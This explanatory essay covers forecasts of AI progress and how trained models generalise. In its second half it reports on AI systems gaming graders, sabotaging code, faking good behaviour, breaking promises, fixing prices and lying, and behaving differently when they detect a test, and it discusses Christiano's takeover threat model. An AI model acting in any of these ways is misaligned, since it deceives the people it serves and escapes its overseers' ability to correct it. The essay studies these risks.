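Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made one of the plainest forecasts in January 2022. He told an interviewer that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because no text explains this. Chatbots were answering questions about such situations correctly within about a year.

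The failure of LeCun's forecast is weaker evidence against the limiting reading than it seems. He assumed that the training text held nothing from which a model could get the answer, but it may well contain thousands of passages about tables, trays and carts. To predict a limit on what a model can do, forecasters need to know which examples its training text lacks, and usually nobody knows this.

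Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was wrong as a forecast of overall progress, since GPT-4 appeared a year later and the gains have continued. Marcus did better on reliability. On 1 January 2025 he predicted that AI agents would be "far from reliable" that year, except perhaps in narrow uses, and even the best system in the Remote Labor Index then failed at nearly all its freelance projects. In 2024 he had also predicted that methods relying on checking answers would help mathematics most. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two years later makes that one of the better forecasts on record, though the forecast follows from how easily people can check mathematics, not from a shortage of examples.

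Gary Marcus's bets are still open. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach general intelligence by 2029, but Musk did not accept. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning an unfamiliar video game, turning written proofs into formal ones and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Models have improved a lot at games and formal proofs, but a panel will have to judge the books.

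Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". That September they tested o1-preview on Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and it solved 97.8 per cent of the standard problems. When they replaced the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones, it solved 52.8 per cent. No earlier language model had reached 5 per cent on that version. On problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, o1-preview solved about 24 per cent. The February claim described the models of the time fairly well, but it did not hold for the whole approach, because GPT-6 Astra later worked out plans for games it had never seen. Kambhampati's group had also recommended pairing models with outside checkers, and much of the later progress came from such pairings.

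### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

A vague ceiling is hard to test without a scale that keeps going. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built the best-known one, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It works like this:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length.
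2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. The researchers fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes faster.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

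If the horizon doubles every d months, then a year from now it will be

27 × 2^(12/d) hours.

A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The older doubling time of seven months gives about 90 hours. So forecasts from two estimates of the same trend differ by a factor of three after only a year.

Extending a trend line also tacitly assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue to drive it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the fast rate would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending and could no longer grow so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

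The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error is quite possible for long tasks, because in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

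Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost regularly with task length, so the flat stretch can't explain the recent growth. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement in ability, so the data cannot show that ability itself is growing exponentially or that it has hit a wall.

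### Do errors compound?

LeCun's mathematical argument for a ceiling says that long answers are almost bound to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

Yann LeCun argued on a lecture slide in March 2023 that a language model's answer is more likely to go wrong the longer it gets. He wrote that this "diverges exponentially" and is "not fixable". If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of making the answer wrong, about 37 per cent of 100-step answers would be correct, but only about 1 in 23,000 answers of 1,000 steps.

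The arithmetic is right if errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. But a model can correct some of its errors. For example, it can run a program it has written and rewrite the faulty line when the program fails. If it corrects 95 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0005 per step. About 95 per cent of 100-step answers are then correct, and 61 per cent of 1,000-step answers.

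Even if a model never corrects its errors, the formula sets no fixed limit on the length of its answers. Half of all answers are still free of errors after about 0.69/e steps, where e is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length a model can manage. Developers would have to keep reducing the error rate to get longer answers.

METR's August 2025 data on GPT-5 can be used to test the other assumptions. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. If it had failed through independent slips at a constant rate, it should have passed some attempts and failed others on nearly every task of about that length, just as six coin tosses usually give a mix of heads and tails and come up all heads only once in 64 tries. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed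 on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depended much more on the task than on chance.

Success also fell more slowly with task length than the formula implies. At a constant rate of failure, a model's success should drop from 80 to 50 per cent when tasks become about three times as long. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), so its success dropped that far only when tasks became more than five times as long. This is only a rough check, because METR measures task length in human minutes, not in the model's own steps.

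LeCun's argument still applies where a model has no way to detect its mistakes, which may be part of why the Qwen3 models lost track of long chains of rotations. It has failed as a general forecast, because the models that handle 27-hour tasks still write one token at a time. If training by reward was the redesign they needed, as a defender could say, then the flaw was fixable. GPT-5's results support the limiting reading better than the formula does, since a model that always fails certain tasks seems to lack something those tasks require.

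### Forecasts that came too early or too late

Scaling enthusiasts have also made many forecasts that did not come true on time. Musk said in April 2024 that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would probably arrive the following year, and it did not. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within "three to six months". By September that may have been true at some companies, but it was not true of software in general.

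In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly strong reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached only about a quarter of that. A model with a horizon of about 12 hours appeared the following February, so the expected jump came roughly half a year late.

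Forecasters with no stake in either view have often underestimated AI, especially in mathematics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) collected predictions from specialists and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. AI achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent.

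The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was solved about a year later. The forecast was not wrong, since 60 per cent is better than even, but spread evenly over 15 years it leaves only about 4 per cent for the first year.

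Forecasts of time horizons are easier to score because they name a number:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November, on new tasks |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November, on new tasks |
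| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project, is a detailed story about how AI might overtake people. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that GPT-5 had fallen far behind AI 2027's curve.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) withdrew her January forecast after seven weeks because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, her original forecast looked far more accurate than its replacement, though the comparison isn't quite fair to her because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over.

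Cotra also doubts that the scale will mean much for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month's work usually breaks into parts. If agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably and hand work to one another with good notes, they might keep going on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. If it did work, a model could complete enormous projects using only the abilities it needs for two weeks' work.

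### What the tasks leave out

METR designs most of its tasks so that a program can score them, and writes instructions that someone new to the project could follow. A 27-hour task is therefore closer to 27 hours of work by a new contractor than by an employee who knows the code and the customers. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and few involve dealing with other people. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

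The November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

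Companies' records of their own work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which would put their 50 per cent horizon at no more than a few hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). How easily the agents' work can be checked doesn't explain that difference very well, because people can test code. Watching a training run for signs of trouble is closer than coding to everyday pattern recognition, but in-house code may also depend on knowledge the agents weren't given.

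Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on METR's chart are badly misleading. He estimates that an extrapolated 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours in September was 133 times what OpenAI measured on its own work, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. The gap is real but probably smaller. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting scores on an index of many benchmarks. Two months later, METR's own figure was 27 hours at 50 per cent success, and the 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80 per cent horizon is about 5 hours, or 25 times OpenAI's figure.

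### How far apart forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence made in the spring of 2026. It defines this as an affordable system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

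The AI Futures Project expects something comparable within about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their forecasts differ from the panel's partly because automating AI research is a narrower goal than matching professionals in every office job, and partly because of timing. The panel answered before the autumn's results, while Lifland and colleagues were responding to METR's new estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

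Anthropic's staff also expect far more of AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Anthropic surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August, and when the polling company asked other adults the Nobel question in September, 44 per cent expected such a capability, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026). Anthropic's employees may be better informed because they use the strongest models every day, but they also have reasons to believe in their employer's product.

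None of these surveys reports what people think happens inside a model, so they can't show directly whether views on pattern recognition explain the gap. Two findings suggest that such views explain rather little of it. Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do today and disagreed only about the future. In the expert panel, Murphy and colleagues attribute only about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

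People who agree about the mechanism can also make very different forecasts. Scott Alexander and *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* both reject the idea that training on prediction caps a model's ability. Alexander expects AI to overtake the best human forecasters within a year or two, and has said he will admit he was wrong if it doesn't. The essay endorses his account of next-token prediction but puts the chance that AI forecasters will soon be "wildly superhuman" at no more than about 15 per cent.

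A more useful question for forecasters is how far skill at checkable tasks will spread to other work. Someone who thinks models learn general procedures has reason to expect the time horizons that companies measure on their own projects to follow METR's upwards after a delay. Someone who thinks models mostly learn what their training covers should expect the gap between the two to persist until developers train on that other work too. Naam found that the gap widened between June and October 2026, but that is a short period, and he compared OpenAI's measurements with an extrapolation that was probably too high.

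## Predicting how models will behave in unfamiliar situations

Suppose developers train a coding assistant to admit when its program fails a test. The assistant might learn to write admissions in conversations that resemble the training ones, to report truthfully on its work, or to do whatever earns a high score. All three produce the same admissions in training, just as a stored table of answers and a procedure for carrying digits can give the same sums for familiar numbers. They lead to different behavior when the assistant is checking a factory's safety records and nobody will score the result.

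A model that only matches patterns is not necessarily safer than one that has learned general strategies. If its behavior depends on familiar content, its bad habits should not carry over to new settings, but its good behavior may not either. A model that has learned general strategies may apply them, good and bad alike, far beyond the tasks where it learned them.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

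In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained several chatbots further on answers containing code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code but also gave toxic answers to general questions. Some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* mentions that they praised dictators and gave malicious advice. Owain Evans, who led the research, calls this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

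Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The harm therefore depended on what the surrounding conversation implied about whoever was writing the code, not only on learning to write insecure code.

### The assistant as a character

A popular explanation is that a language model portrays characters. To predict a novel or a forum argument, it has to predict what particular people would say, so it learns to portray many characters during pretraining. The pseudonymous writer janus set out an early version of this idea in the 2022 essay "Simulators". At Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop it in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with that character.

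On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character).

Suppose a helpful programmer would slip a security hole into one in 1,000 answers, and a malicious programmer would do so in half of them. A single insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 500. If the user asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, so the odds would hardly change. This fits the teaching control well. It also fits a stranger result, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names later said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues think it is probably too strong to claim that training only updates such odds.

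Evidence from inside GPT-4o supports the explanation. Researchers found a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Strengthening it produced more harmful answers, and suppressing it produced fewer. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the extra training seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned in pretraining.

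The explanation also implies that stories about AI in a model's training text should affect how the model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this by changing how much of the pretraining text describes AI systems behaving well or badly. Models behaved worse when trained on more bad examples and better when trained on more good ones. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

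The character view predicts that a deployed assistant will behave in recognisably human ways, including some odd mistakes. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Its post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

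Human writing contains almost every kind of character, so the pattern-recognition view can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. One could say it was imitating a ruthless trader, but if it had refused, one could have said it was imitating a scrupulous one. The view explains more when it lets us predict how a change in the training data will change behaviour, as it does for training on requested and unrequested insecure code.

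The view that a model simulates a character may also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the *user* tosses a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the model before post-training usually gave the two results nearly equal chances. So post-training had changed Claude's predictions even for words that were not the Assistant's, which shouldn't happen in a neutral simulator of characters. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't settle how much of a model's behaviour its character explains, and they expect that much more post-training could create goals that belong to no character.

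### Learning to please the grader

Reward training is the most likely source of such goals, because it strengthens whatever scores well. It can also produce emergent misalignment. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reward on tasks that Anthropic actually uses. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

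A cheating model might have learned a few tricks, or it might have learned to aim at the score in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree:

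1. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and guides stating that the grader prefers one style of code and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

The score is

R(grader wants the style, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't),

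where R is the share of answers that use the style. It is positive if the model sides with the grader. Both parties have to be in the documents. In early trials that mentioned only one, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test. GPT-5.5 did so, and handed in the code that users would prefer.

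They applied the method to four stages of a reward-training run for OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions favored the grader more than earlier ones did when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less across versions when the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead.

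They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job:

| Broke its promise when the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

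The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The documents show that the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that honesty scores well. They did not make it dishonest, since it had broken the promise about as often before it saw them. In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept the promise, and broke it.

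Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests were also more reward-seeking. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the increase suggests that GPT-OSS, at least, had learned something broader than those tricks.

This is good evidence that reward training can teach a model to try to satisfy its grader, but limited evidence about how often that happens. The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Developers train models extensively on code, and coding tasks often contain clear signs of what the grader checks. A second honesty test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result, so the effect may extend beyond coding.

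### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

Nobody has to reward a trait for it to spread. Evolutionary biologists describe this with the Price equation. In its simplest form, where each attempt leaves copies in proportion to its reward, the change in how common a trait is equals

Cov(reward, trait) / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's attempts include a guess about what the grader will check. If those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, the covariance between guessing and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives a rise of 0.1, so guessing goes from 50 to 60 per cent of attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a toy model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. A trait that had no direct effect on reward became more common when it tended to accompany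 good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. It could not become more common if none of the actions showed it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, builds a more detailed framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

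Training on many kinds of task favors general strategies over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose a model is rewarded for 1,000 successes. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task is reinforced 1,000 times. If ten come from each of 100 kinds, and each kind has its own trick, each trick is reinforced ten times. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks and supplying it, can be reinforced 1,000 times in either case, provided that practice on one kind of task strengthens it on the others. Varied examples also helped small networks learn general procedures for following chains of assignments. Varied training can make a model's motives more general, as well as its skills.

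But doing what the developers intended is as general a strategy as doing what the grader rewards, so variety in the training tasks alone doesn't favour either one. Grading mistakes favour following the grader. Suppose the grader departs from the developers' intentions on 2 tasks in 100. A model that follows the intentions then earns 98 points for every 100 earned by a model that follows the grader. If the two strategies start out equally common and spread in proportion to reward, following the grader has a share of about 88 per cent after 100 rounds. Without grading mistakes, the shares would stay equal, but the developers couldn't tell from the scores which strategy a model was using.

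Training a model to behave well can also generalize. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. GPT-OSS-20B improved in subjects outside its training and became harder to prompt into playing a bad character. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

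### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He puts the chance at about 50 per cent if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) reports that he wants the laboratories to stop work on better algorithms now.

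Part of his reasoning is the problem that Højmark and colleagues measured. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he fears training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current method is more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control.

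One serious reason for doubt is that the training data contains no close examples of taking over, and there is no safe way to practise it and check the result. Models have so far been weakest where they lack both familiarity and a reliable check. Christiano argues that this offers little protection, because even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people little chance of competing with it. The same disagreement, about how far skill at checkable tasks spreads to other work, divides forecasters of capability.

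It is also uncertain whether a model that tries to please its grader would go on to seize power. A model that cares only about its score on the current task has little reason to plan for next year, and its developers can redirect it by changing what they reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that training could instead favour one of several related motives. A more dangerous kind of model would please graders to avoid being retrained, and would stop once they had no power over it. The experiments on o3 cannot distinguish between these kinds of model, so they neither confirm nor rule out what Christiano fears.

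Others doubt the timing. A guest interviewed by podcaster Robert Wiblin gave 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world, though he could not rule out its arrival in nine months. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution, is closer to Christiano on timing. He told Tom Reed that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, and that companies' plans for controlling it might work but there is no compelling evidence that they will. Christiano's percentages are his own judgement, and none of these experiments gives a probability of takeover, but they make it harder to dismiss the idea that a model could behave well in training for a reason that fails later.

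### Telling the explanations apart

Character imitation, general reward-seeking and narrow habit lead to different predictions:

| Test | Character imitation | General reward-seeking | Narrow habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only what the model has learned about its grader | Little change, unless the character is eager to impress examiners | Behaviour follows the grader | Little or no change |
| Train on a harmful act that the user did or did not request | Harm spreads only if the user did not request it | Harm spreads if the act taught the model to aim at the score | Harm stays on similar tasks |
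| Add stories about well-behaved AI to pretraining | Lasting improvement | Improvement fades as reward training continues | Improvement only in similar settings |
| Give the model a new kind of task with no sign of a grader | The same character traits | Good conduct may lapse | Conduct depends on resemblance to training |

Each explanation best fits some of the results so far. The insecure-code controls support character imitation, and the late o3 version's broken promises support reward-seeking. The model that behaved well in chats but not as an agent looks more like narrow habit. One model could combine all three. Højmark and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its reward training.

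The final test in the table matters most for safety and is the hardest to run, because a capable model may detect that it is being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Reading a model's reasoning only partly solves this. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic's monitors found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account, even though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

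Changing what a model has learned about its grader avoids some of these difficulties, and researchers could repeat that experiment on tasks quite unlike programming, such as giving medical advice or negotiating. A model that still followed the grader there would have learned a general strategy, whereas one that did so only on tasks resembling its reward training would have learned something closer to a habit.
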